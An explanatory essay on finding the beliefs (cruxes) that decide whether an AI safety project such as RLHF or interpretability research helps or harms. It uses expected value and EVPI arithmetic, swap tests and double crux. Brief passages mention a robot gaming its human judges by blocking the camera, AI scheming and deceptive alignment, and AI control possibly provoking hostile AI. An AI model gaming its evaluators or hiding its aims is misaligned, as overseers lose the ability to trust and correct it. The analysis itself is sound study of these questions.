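# Finding the beliefs that decide whether an AI safety project helps or harms

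## Why people who want the same thing disagree about whether a safety project helps

AI safety work aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence through technical research on how AI systems behave, proposals for regulation, and campaigns to persuade governments and the public that the danger is real. The people who do this work mostly share that aim but often disagree about whether a particular project serves it. One researcher might see a new training method as protection against a dangerous system, while a colleague with the same fears thinks the method will only bring that system sooner. Techniques for tracing such a disagreement to the beliefs behind it include structured conversations between two people, scored forecasts and, more recently, language models used to search for those beliefs.

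The two researchers disagree about the project's sign, meaning whether its expected effect is good (positive) or bad (negative). The expected effect is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A project with a 60% chance of preventing one unit of harm and a 40% chance of causing two units has an expected effect of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. Its sign is negative even though it will probably help. Two funders who agree on a project's sign but disagree on the size of its effect will argue about how much money it deserves. If they disagree on the sign, one would fund the project and the other would pay to stop it.

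A couple is choosing a lock for a front door with a glass panel. A lock that needs a key on the inside stops a burglar who breaks the glass and reaches for the latch, but it also slows the family's escape from a fire. Both want the family safe, but she is worried about burglars and he is worried about fire. They have different threat models, or accounts of how the harm would come about, so she thinks the lock would help and he thinks it would do harm. His objection may rest on a crux, which is a belief that would change his verdict if he gave it up. For example, he may believe that nobody would find the key in the dark. If he becomes convinced that the family would find it on a hook beside the door, he will accept the lock.

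In AI safety, a threat model is an account of how AI could cause serious harm. The harm might come from misaligned systems (ones that pursue goals nobody intended), from people who misuse AI, or from a small group that uses it to take power. Suppose a funder is considering a grant for a tool that detects when an AI model is deceiving its developer. She believes the developer will release its next model on schedule with or without the tool. That belief is a crux for her if the opposite belief would turn her against the grant. It could, because a developer that would otherwise have held the model back might treat the tool as permission to release it while it is still dangerous.

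### How safety work can do harm

The most familiar objection to safety work is that it unintentionally speeds up AI progress, an effect called a capabilities externality. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways this can happen. Safety work can increase AI companies' revenue. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made OpenAI's GPT-4 more useful, so customers had more reason to pay for it and OpenAI had more to spend on its successor. Safety research can also give ideas to people working on capabilities. A team that extended the amount of text a model can handle credited inspiration from interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings. Warnings about AI can speed it up too, since an argument that AI could be very dangerous is usually also an argument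 that it could be very powerful. Worries about large-scale risk played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

How much safety work accidentally advances capabilities overall is less clear. Guest and colleagues point out that a great many people already work on capabilities deliberately, so accidental contributions may make little difference. Researchers still dispute whether RLHF and published interpretability findings have done more harm than good.

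Safety work can also reassure people who ought to stay worried. Guest and colleagues describe an experiment in which human judges were training a robot to grasp objects, and it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. A training method can produce the appearance of good behaviour in the same way. Even a method that works can give false reassurance if it works only on today's systems. Microsoft could probably have used RLHF to make its erratic Bing chatbot behave better. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been better off because it didn't, since the chatbot did little damage and made many more people aware of the problem.

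Safety work can also do harm when nobody holds a false belief, a problem that Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a system gains its developer 10 units and society as a whole 30, but that in a catastrophe the developer would lose 20 and society 1,000. The developer gains from release whenever the risk of catastrophe is below 50%, while society gains only when it is below 3%. Safety work that cuts the risk from 60% to 20% therefore leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have withheld, with an expected net loss to society of 170. Work that cuts the risk to 1% gives society a net gain of 20. The same research programme could therefore be harmful halfway through and beneficial by the end.

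In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) extends this reasoning to the choice of research topics. Some problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can see them and will probably hold back a system until they are solved. Others are obscure enough that leaders would release the system anyway. Solving the legible problems brings release forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones, so the work may do more harm than good. Dai argues that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

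A commenter on the essay pointed out that Wei Dai's argument against working on visible problems depends on the "halt assumption", the belief that decision-makers will stop if they can see unsolved problems. The commenter doubted it. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. One contract is weak evidence about what leaders would do with a far more dangerous system, but it is the right kind of evidence. If visible problems do not delay release, solving them cannot bring release forward, and Wei Dai's argument fails.

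Political backlash is harder to assess. Schmied (2026) warns in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* that regulation may be badly designed and that campaigners may turn people against the cause. Campaigners may also attract support they do not want. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes popular enthusiasm for young men who attack chief executives, extending far beyond the circles that worry about superintelligence. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, thinks that the people who warned campaigners about "downside risks" were wrong. He describes a campaign by ControlAI, which briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year. Of these, 112 backed its campaign on binding regulation and extinction risk. That is a good result, and it counts against the idea that frank talk of extinction repels politicians,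 but a count of supporters leaves out anyone the campaign put off.

Safety work also shifts power. An AI system that reliably does what its developer wants is more useful to a developer with bad intentions, and a totalitarian government could use one for surveillance or to entrench itself. Schmied worries that many safety projects make a takeover by humans more likely relative to a takeover by AI, and that a human takeover might be worse.

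Lastly, AI systems may be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. If so, the monitoring and restrictions that researchers call AI control could harm them. Schmied adds that attempts at control might also make AI systems hostile to the people who impose them, particularly if the systems' behaviour resembles human role-play. Some people also worry that stories of AI doom in the training data teach models to act them out, but Schmied expects later training to override this effect and so leaves it off the list. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), however, contends that discourse about AI does cause self-fulfilling misalignment.

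### One effect, opposite signs

Some of these routes work against each other, and access to AI is the clearest example. If many companies and countries have powerful AI, no small group can easily use it to dominate everyone else. But wider access also gives the technology to more people who would use it to attack computer networks or make a pathogen, and it leaves regulators with more projects to watch. Two people can agree that a policy will spread access and still disagree about whether it helps or harms, because one fears tyranny and the other fears misuse or a loss of control.

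People who want the same thing can disagree about a safety project simply because they assign different probabilities to the same risk. In a November 2025 episode of 80,000 Hours, a podcast about careers and global problems, the host Rob Wiblin said that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping AI in a few hands would cut that chance by a fifth and add two percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Someone who starts at 50% would expect the policy to lower the risk of losing control by ten points, while someone who starts at 0.1% would expect it to lower that risk by only 0.02 points, and both would expect the same two-point increase in the risk of tyranny.

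Wiblin's guest, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, questioned a different step. She doubts that restricting access to models would prevent their misuse for long, because the cost of reproducing a capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it, and preventing its spread would take increasingly intrusive surveillance. She would rather use the time before a capability spreads to build defences. Wiblin replied that there may be no adequate defences against engineered pandemics. Toner also thinks that people conflate two threat models for biological weapons, the novice who copies a known pathogen and the expert who designs a worse one. She thinks a central disagreement is whether AI will remain a tool. If it does, concentrated power is still a worry, but AI takeover largely is not.

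### How close the odds are to even

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks considerations like these leave almost any project about as likely to harm as to help. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview released in October 2025, Wiblin asked whether someone could be 60% confident that a project does good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky answered. He expects the figure to approach "50+ε%", where ε is a very small amount, as people discover more considerations they had missed.

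His example was research that detects whether an AI is scheming against its developers. People might adopt a method that fails in place of one that would have worked, or the method might work and everyone might relax too soon. He also thinks AI differs from global health, where nearly everybody wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, because in AI some coalition is trying to do the opposite of whatever a person is trying to do.

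Part of the gap between the two men comes from the period they had in mind. Karnofsky was judging effects on humanity's future over billions of years. Wiblin suggested 60/40 odds that people 20 to 50 years from now would judge work on alignment, interpretability and security to have done good, and Karnofsky broadly accepted that a narrower scope makes such odds more reasonable. Both were also discussing the chance of doing good, which is a separate question from whether the expected effect is positive. Karnofsky still recommends the field because a slight edge in the odds can be worth a lot when the stakes are very large.

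Wiblin then asked about doubling every kind of safety work at once, and Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better than 51/49. This is true if each project has a 51% chance of helping, all effects are equally large and no project's outcome depends on another's. The probability that helpful projects outnumber harmful ones is then about 58% among 101 projects and about 98% among 10,001. But the outcomes of real projects are not independent. If many projects make AI more profitable, and faster progress is bad, those projects do harm together, and adding more of them does not improve the odds.

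Others are more confident. In the 80,000 Hours conversation with Toner, Wiblin called funding for most technical safety research a "real no-brainer". His reason was that a method for finding hidden goals in a model helps whether the goals arose by accident or a would-be dictator planted them. Guest and colleagues set out ways alignment work can go wrong but remain confident that institutions can manage the problems well enough to make the work very beneficial overall. Schmied tentatively puts the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at perhaps 60%. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Quotes*, however, doubts that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects precisely enough to say whether they are positive on balance without making an arbitrary choice.

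In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, was asked to imagine that, a hundred years on, his research had clearly been bad for the long-term future, and to say what had happened. His first answer, which is missing from Schmied's list, was that he had crowded out people who would have done the work better. His second was that he had persuaded others of things that were false. He noted that if he is 80% sure of a claim and wins people over, there is still a 20% chance that he has pushed them the wrong way, and that over many claims this is bound to happen. Further down, he listed giving social cover to irresponsible projects, creating a false sense that alignment is under control, and developing techniques that hasten dangerous AI because developers need them to build or profit from it. The exercise turns a vague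 worry about backfire into specific causal stories, so a person can ask whether believing each one would change the verdict.

Christiano thought that a serious effort to do good is much more likely to make no difference than to do harm, and that when people put numbers on the downsides, these seldom add up to much. He reasoned that even if he worked full-time on advancing AI, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the work on alignment. Another participant objected that if safety researchers understand something important that the rest of the field has missed, their accidental contribution to capabilities could be out of proportion to their numbers. Christiano granted that perhaps half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in the end, through consequences that nobody could have foreseen. Karnofsky holds a similar view on that point, but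 the two differ over how heavily to count foreseeable harms. At least one head of a research organisation has left the post over similar doubts.

### Facts, effects and values

People may disagree about whether a safety project helps because they disagree about facts, about the project's effects, or about values. One question of fact is how likely today's training methods are to produce systems with goals of their own. Questions about effects include whether a developer would delay a release until a safety tool is ready, and whether a campaign wins more lawmakers than it loses. Two questions are largely about values: whether rule by a cruel human would be worse than rule by an AI, and how much weight suffering should have against happiness.

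Disagreements about AI control can involve facts, causal effects and values. Whether control helps or harms depends on whether AI systems can suffer, whether monitoring and restricting them would make them suffer, and how much their suffering should count against human safety. Crux-finding works best on facts and causal effects, because two people can say in advance which observation would change their minds, and they can sometimes make that observation. But someone who thinks machine suffering doesn't matter has no reason to change that view if an experiment shows that machines suffer. Crux-finding can still show that such a disagreement is about values, so the two sides can avoid arguing over evidence that wouldn't change either's mind.

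## Working out which belief flips the verdict

When a verdict on a project depends on a factual belief, arithmetic shows how sure a person must be of that belief before the project is worth doing. For the funder considering the deception-detection tool, the key belief, C, is that developers will hold back a model that fails the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool is worth +4 if C is true and −6 if C is false, because the tool would then give false reassurance. If she gives C a probability of P, the tool's expected value is 4P − 6(1 − P), or 10P − 6, which is zero at the break-even probability of 0.6. She puts P at 0.7, which makes the expected value +1.0, so she should fund the tool.

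Doctors can use the same calculation to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) credit it to Pauker and Kassirer in *The threshold model revisited* and write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. With B = 4 and H = 6, the formula gives 0.6 again. Only the ratio matters, so stakes of +40 and −60 would give the same threshold. That helps in AI safety, where hardly anyone can say how much good a project would do in absolute terms, but people may have a view on whether its failure would do somewhat more harm than its success would do good.

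Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that if doctors define a disease by the outcome the treatment is supposed to prevent, they count that outcome twice in the formula. The funder would make a similar mistake if she defined C as "the tool will reduce risk", which is the verdict itself, so C has to be a claim about what developers do.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients weigh harms and benefits differently. A second funder might think harm caused by his own grant is twice as bad as harm he failed to prevent. He would replace the 6 with 12, and his break-even probability would rise to 0.75. At P = 0.7 he would reject the tool even though he agreed with the first funder about every fact.

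### What an answer would be worth

The first funder could try to find out whether C is true before she decides. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the most that finding out could be worth to her. If she decides now, she expects +1.0. If she learned the answer first, she would fund the tool in the 70% of cases where C is true and gain 4, and turn it down in the other 30% and gain nothing. That averages 2.8, so the EVPI is 1.8, which equals the loss of 6 she would avoid times the 30% chance that C is false.

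Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) as the expected benefit of choosing with perfect information minus the expected benefit of the best choice on current information. They use the term only for learning everything that is uncertain, and call the value of learning one quantity the expected value of partial perfect information. The two are equal when only one quantity is uncertain.

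Their worked example is a policy that halves air pollution from traffic. Their model predicts that it would prevent about 375 strokes a year, with a plausible range from roughly 120 to 800, and they suppose that the policy is worth its cost only if it prevents more than 500. On current information, the authority should therefore not adopt it. Learning that the true figure was 200 would be worth nothing, because the authority still wouldn't adopt the policy. If it learned that the figure was 600, it would adopt the policy, for a net benefit equivalent to preventing 100 strokes.

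A question can move someone's estimate a long way without being worth asking. Suppose the funder could find out whether a developer's head of safety privately supports the tool. If the answer is yes, the funder's probability for C rises to 0.79 and the tool's value to +1.9. If it is no, they fall to 0.61 and +0.1. She funds the tool either way, so the question's EVPI is zero. Its score on the Forecasting Research Institute's VOI measure, which is based on how far an answer is expected to move someone's probability, would be above zero. By contrast, a question that is equally likely to leave the value at +2.5 or −0.5 is worth 0.25, because half the time the answer stops her from funding a tool with an expected loss of 0.5.

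For this project EVPI is highest at the break-even point, where it is 2.4, and falls to 0.3 by the time she is 95% sure of C. But the beliefs closest to break-even are not always the ones to investigate. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, studied measures of closeness to break-even in medicine and found that they reflect only how likely a decision is to change. The gain from changing it is often small, so these measures can greatly exaggerate how much an uncertainty matters. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth +0.2 or −0.1. Learning which would change the decision half the time, compared with 30% of the time for C, but the EVPI is only 0.05.

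Often nobody can give a single probability. If the funder can only say that P(C) is between 0.4 and 0.8, the tool's value is between −2 and +2. She knows which belief to investigate, but she still can't say whether the project does good or harm. Taking the midpoint doesn't help, because the tool's value is zero at 0.6. Picking any other point would be an arbitrary choice of the kind DiGiovanni objects to.

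### Swapping beliefs between two people

Two people who disagree can also run what we'll call a swap test. Each adopts the other's beliefs one at a time, keeps the rest of their own, and sees whether the verdict changes.

In an invented example, Ana and Ben disagree about a research project. Both think its value is 10p − 6q, where p is the chance that the work helps in time and q is the chance that it speeds up dangerous progress. Ana believes p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, which gives +3.2. Ben believes p = 0.2 and q = 0.6, which gives −1.6. The table shows the value for every combination of their beliefs.

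| | Ana's q (0.3) | Ben's q (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's p (0.5)** | +3.2 | +1.4 |
| **Ben's p (0.2)** | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Ben changes his verdict if he adopts either of Ana's beliefs. Her p brings him to +1.4, and her q brings him to +0.2. Ana turns against the project only if she adopts both of Ben's beliefs. No single belief is therefore a crux for both of them. For p to be a shared crux, both values in the top row would have to be positive and both in the bottom row negative.

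Ana could still be wrong, and she and Ben could easily talk it over without finding out. Ben raises his doubts about p, and Ana correctly replies that they wouldn't change her mind. He then raises his doubts about q, and she correctly says the same. She may never notice that the two objections together would defeat her case.

The result is also sensitive to small changes in p. With her own q, Ana breaks even at p = 0.18, just below Ben's 0.2. If Ben had said 0.17, adopting his p would have brought her to −0.1, and p would have been a crux for both. Nobody can tell a 17% chance from a 20% chance in a matter like this, so Ana and Ben should try slightly different numbers before they conclude that they share no crux.

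The swap test resembles one-way sensitivity analysis, in which modellers vary one input at a time. Jackson and colleagues warn that an input that seems unimportant in such an analysis may still be worth learning about. They vary the four parameters of their pollution-and-stroke curve together, since any new data would probably inform all four. Ana and Ben might likewise vary p and q together. Perhaps Ben is pessimistic about both because he thinks dangerous AI is only two years away, which leaves little time for the work to help and makes any speed-up more harmful. His view of the timing could then be a crux for both him and Ana, even though neither p nor q is a crux on its own.

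### Was research on RLHF good on balance?

People in real disputes seldom give numbers for p and q, but they sometimes say what would change their minds. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But he thought researchers would learn more about those failures by building the method than by arguing about it. More ambitious schemes, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also need much of the same machinery.

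OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two months earlier, and it was on many readers' minds. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was the most persistent critic in the comments. The main beliefs in dispute were these:

| Belief | Christiano | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF made ChatGPT a commercial success | Doubts it, and gives more credit to the free, easy chat window | Habryka thinks RLHF explains most of it |
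| Others would soon have developed RLHF anyway | Yes | Habryka is sceptical |
| Slower progress now means a more abrupt jump later | Yes, and this cancels most of the benefit of delay | One commenter would rather people also chose not to rush later |
| RLHF hides faults that would otherwise force deeper fixes | No, because developers would find other superficial fixes | Some think it creates false security |
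| RLHF is less safe than imitating people or steering a model with prompts | Probably not, though he is unsure | Several commenters think so |
| Training on human judgements can align systems somewhat beyond human level | Thinks it has a good chance | Some think the whole approach is impractical |

The last belief is a crux for Christiano. He wrote that if the approach couldn't work, that would be "a pretty powerful argument against RLHF", largely because most of the benefits he claimed wouldn't be real. In Ana and Ben's terms, p would fall to nearly zero, and even a small q would then make the value negative. He still held the belief because he thought most arguments that the approach must fail apply only at some unknown point beyond human ability. He also thought the case for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while hiding other aims, could support a probability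 of 50% but not 90%.

Habryka's crux was different. He had spent two years arguing that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, and he recalled that the main crux in those conversations was whether it would, not whether somebody else would have done the work. He now estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano found this estimate totally unreasonable.

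The argument began with one side calling the other's figure unreasonable. Once they compared what they were counting, it became a disagreement about how many weeks sooner powerful AI would arrive because OpenAI released ChatGPT. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for the year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably agree to that. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought this money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most investment does.

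Swapping those estimates would probably not change Christiano's verdict by itself. In a footnote he added later, he wrote that bringing forward a wake-up call like ChatGPT by a week was not a major harm and might even be a benefit. Sixteen weeks is harder to dismiss, but he also believes that slowing progress now mostly leads to faster progress later. Like Ana, he would probably have to give up two beliefs at once to change his verdict. Habryka would lose much of his objection if he accepted Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks, although he also worried that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

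Christiano and Habryka came closest to a testable question when Christiano said that ordinary supervised training on good sample conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. Habryka disagreed and called this the likely crux. Two OpenAI models provided some evidence. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that reviewers had rated highest, and used full RLHF on its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. A commenter who worked with the models most days noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002, and a much less obvious one from 002 to 003. But OpenAI may have changed other things between 002 and 003, including the training data.

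The Bing chatbot provided another comparison. Habryka believed, based on an outside guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. He considered the result commercially unviable and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. Another commenter blamed bad training instead, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Neither comparison settles the question, because both mix the effect of RLHF with the effect of everything else the companies did.

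A commenter raised another objection, which resembles a swap test but isn't one. It held that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and that if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up capabilities. The second half assumes the work was harmful overall without weighing that harm against the good it did. The first half is wrong, as Christiano pointed out, because doing something earlier matters. If other people would have done the same work a little later, both its benefits and its harms shrink, and the verdict flips only if one shrinks more than the other. Christiano thought the harms shrank more, because his team had worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, which gave safety researchers a head start while doing little harm.

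RLHF has since become common practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney et al., ICLR 2026) calls it the standard way to align language models with human preferences, while noting doubts about how well it serves users who want different things. Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) teaches it alongside RLVR, which rewards a model for answers a program can check. This wide adoption fits Christiano's belief that others would have developed RLHF anyway, but it is weak evidence because later adopters had already seen OpenAI use it.

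The evidence is more encouraging on the belief that would change Christiano's verdict. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become better aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, including how well they comply with their developers' specifications. It also says that this improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes, and lists robustness against deliberate attack among the problems not yet fully solved. This is what we would expect if Christiano is right that the approach can work, but many of his critics would expect it too, because they predicted the worst failures for systems well beyond human level.

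The suspicion that safety work advances capabilities also persists. *What just happened?*, a later retrospective, argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted the idea of alignment research towards boosting capabilities. Its author admits downvoting an earlier post on the subject, probably out of fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. If others did the same, votes on these forums are a poor guide to what people thought of RLHF at the time.

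### Whether to publish interpretability research

Soon after the argument about RLHF, a similar one began over interpretability. H3, a new design for language models, had drawn on research into how existing models work. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* remembers safety researchers on Twitter worrying that their field was giving away ideas for more capable AI.

That worry helped prompt *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023). Mechanistic interpretability tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular computations. Hobbhahn and Chan thought publishing such work was clearly good as long as it didn't advance capabilities more than alignment. Publication lets more people build on the work and check it, and helps newcomers get noticed. But an insight might improve models directly or inspire someone else to improve them, and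 good tools could help developers test changes faster.

At the time, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case in which an attempt to make a network easier to interpret had also made it more capable. They knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that a major motivation was Anthropic's work on induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. However, they suspected that interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it wasn't yet good enough to do much for anything. They expected its usefulness for safety and for capabilities to grow in proportion. If that's right, better interpretability makes the net effect larger without changing its sign, just as doubling both terms in Ana and Ben's formula doubles the total. They also thought that a few findings would have most of the impact, so five harmless papers are poor evidence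 that a major one will be harmless too.

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed varying the audience. A researcher can send a finding to a few trusted colleagues, post it on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put it on a public preprint server, or submit it to a big conference. They would start with the small circle for insights into how networks work in general, and publish widely when the finding is, say, another example of a known mechanism. This narrows the disagreement, since two people can dispute the value of a conference paper but agree on sharing the finding with ten colleagues.

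They also collected opinions, and more people joined in the comments on their post. The participants relied on different beliefs:

- One commenter supported publishing because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. A strong reason to think that a particular finding would advance capabilities would change his mind about that finding, but a general suspicion of the field would not.
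- A contributor named Lucius thought that aligning a model might require understanding it well enough to write something as good as GPT-2 by hand. Anyone who understood that much could probably also build far more capable models. The field's harmless record would not reassure him, because he attributed it to the field's weakness. He would have to believe that researchers could learn to control models without learning to improve them.
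- The blogger 1a3orn, whom a commenter quoted, expected publication to speed up capabilities and was still in favour. He would accept AI being six months further ahead in five years' time if everyone could then look inside their models with good tools. Tools get better when thousands of people use them. He thought secrecy would cost much less if interpretability depended on one big insight, so this is the belief that could flip him.
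- James Payor admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, which includes the research on induction heads, but thought that publishing it had probably done harm. Improving models is easier than understanding them, he argued, and far more people are trying to do it.
- Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wanted to go "full steam ahead". He considered the choice of what to research more important than the choice of whether to publish, because a project that would do harm if published is usually not worth doing.

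1a3orn already assumes that interpretability advances capabilities, so whether it does is not a crux for everyone. A better candidate is whether most of the people attracted by great interpretability papers go into interpretability or capabilities. Another participant told Payor that these papers draw in talented researchers who then do useful safety work, and Payor answered that they also inspire people to design better models. Payor would lose much of his case if he became convinced that most of these people go into interpretability. If the other participant became convinced that most go into capabilities, the benefit he described would largely disappear. Somebody could investigate this by looking at what researchers who cite the transformer-circuits papers went on to do.

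Two commenters discussed a bet on a survey that would ask good machine-learning engineers to list the ten best things to read to improve at their job. The bet was on whether any interpretability work by Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, would be among the ten most often named. Like the question of whether a value is +1.9 or +0.1, the survey might have shifted both commenters' estimates but probably wouldn't have changed either verdict. The one who doubted that Olah would make the list had a separate reason to publish, the small size of his field. The other thought that even nuclear physicists with no interest in weapons had helped make them possible.

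Later evidence about capabilities is mixed. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* knew of no real capabilities advance from interpretability that had held up in larger models, though he added that a single one could matter a great deal. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits the study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, with numerous fundamental improvements. They disagree partly because Potts counts informal analysis guided by intuition, which he distinguishes from the highly structured kind that is most prominent in the field. He also wants researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, hopes in *On optimism for interpretability* for a move from unreliable AI to "intentionally designed systems". As more researchers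 pursue such aims, the harmless record as of 2023 becomes less reassuring.

However, the fact that research would lead to better models isn't necessarily a reason not to publish it. Hobbhahn and Chan pointed out that the world may be safer if developers improve AI by understanding it rather than by scale and trial and error. They also warned that other developers might quickly modify an interpretable design until nobody could interpret it.

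Meanwhile, the expected benefits have become more modest. Nanda wrote in 2023 that if researchers remained as bad at interpretability as they were then, they should give up and do something else. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how his team at Google DeepMind has since moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress on practical test tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained the change as a way to have more impact on the safety of today's models. Anyone who favoured publication because they expected a full understanding of neural networks now has a reason to lower p. The change matters less to Lucius, who feared publication because he expected the same thing, and who can now lower q as well.

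The case for open checking has held up better. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a 2026 conference paper by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, reports that many findings go unused in areas such as medical AI because the people responsible can't certify that the findings are valid. It describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study later found that both were partly correct but had used methods too different to compare. If the first two teams had kept their results to themselves, the conflict would have been much harder to discover.

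## Double crux: two people look for the belief they both depend on

Christiano and Habryka reached their likely crux only after a long argument in a comment thread. Double crux is a conversation technique in which two people look for such a crux from the start. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and was teaching the technique by 2015. Duncan Sabien, then an instructor there, wrote the best-known accounts of it. Eli Tyre has taught it more than anyone else connected with CFAR.

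In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien points out that people who want to win an argument have a reason to hide how their beliefs fit together. Someone with one decisive reason may bury it among eleven others, and the opponent then wastes time rebutting the ones that don't matter. But each person knows their own beliefs far better than the other does. If both want the truth, they can save a lot of effort by telling each other which of their reasons are decisive.

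The procedure has five steps. The pair find a disagreement, make it concrete, look for a belief that is a crux for both of them, check that it is one, and repeat the process on that belief.

### A disagreement about a training course

In an invented example, Ruth and Karim run a small fund and have to decide whether to pay for a course that retrains software engineers as AI safety researchers. Ruth thinks the course would reduce the risk from AI, but Karim thinks it would increase that risk.

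They begin by making the question concrete. "Is it good to train more people?" is too vague, so they ask whether the fund should pay for 40 places next year. Sabien recommends arguing about actions and specific cases, and agreeing on what words mean. The chapter retells how Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s, discovered that his analysts had all agreed to call something a "serious possibility" while having in mind probabilities from 20% to 80%. In *New post*, a set of notes on the technique, Tyre estimates that about half of disagreements disappear once people get specific.

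Ruth and Karim still disagree, so each writes a list of cruxes. Ruth's list includes the belief that most graduates will go into safety work. Karim's includes the belief that most will end up making AI more capable. Both beliefs are about what the graduates do next, so that question is a good candidate for a double crux.

To check it, they use four moves from Tyre's *The Basic Double Crux pattern*. Ruth puts Karim's point in her own words, and he confirms that she has understood it. She asks whether he would support the course if he learned that most graduates didn't work on capabilities, and he says he would. Then he asks whether she believes most of them will work on capabilities, and she says she doesn't. He asks whether she would oppose the course if she learned that they would. "Yes," she says. "We'd be paying to train the companies' staff."

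They seem to have a double crux, but Sabien advises people to spend some time imagining that they have learned the answer. Karim imagines learning that most graduates went into safety work, and he is still uneasy. He realises he has been counting the safety teams at AI companies as part of the problem, because he thinks they mostly make products easier to sell. Ruth has been counting them as safety researchers. They look up the course's 40 past graduates and find that 10 do safety research at universities and charities, 22 are on company safety teams and 8 work on capabilities. Ruth therefore counts 32 of the 40 as having gone into safety, while Karim counts 30 as making AI more capable.

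So they repeat the process one level down, for the 22. Ruth says she would vote against the course if most of them spend their time making products more useful. Karim says he would vote for it if most of them spend their time testing models for dangerous behaviour. They can write to all 22 and ask.

Neither Ruth nor Karim has changed their mind about the course, but they have succeeded by Sabien's standard, which is that both people accept the same if-then statements. They now agree that the fund should pay if the 22 mostly test for danger and refuse if they mostly improve products. Two people can reach that kind of agreement in an afternoon, even if the evidence takes months to arrive. Ruth and Karim can now research which kind of work the 22 mostly do instead of arguing over their conclusions.

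A and B are equivalent only given everything else that Ruth and Karim believe. This answers an objection from a reader of Sabien's original essay on the technique, who argued that if B implies A, and not-B implies not-A, then the two are logically equivalent, so B can't explain anything. The equivalence is useful because finding out how 22 people spend their working day is much easier than finding out whether a course makes the world safer.

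Tyre doesn't endorse following the five steps in order, and finds that double cruxes emerge less often from comparing lists than from people asking themselves whether a point the other has just made is a crux for them. Tyre also recommends a facilitator and prefers to set aside at least four hours, most of which is spent on defensiveness and on translating one person's way of thinking into the other's. The technique suits pairs like Ruth and Karim, who have strong intuitions and have to make a real decision together, but many disputes in AI safety are between people who can go their separate ways.

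A pair can also find a double crux that doesn't help. In one of Tyre's sessions, a participant was arguing about whether advertising is bad on balance, and the crux turned out to be how bad its bad effects are. That met the definition of a double crux but only restated the disagreement. Ruth and Karim would have had the same problem if they had settled on "how much harm the course does".

### Aumann's agreement theorem

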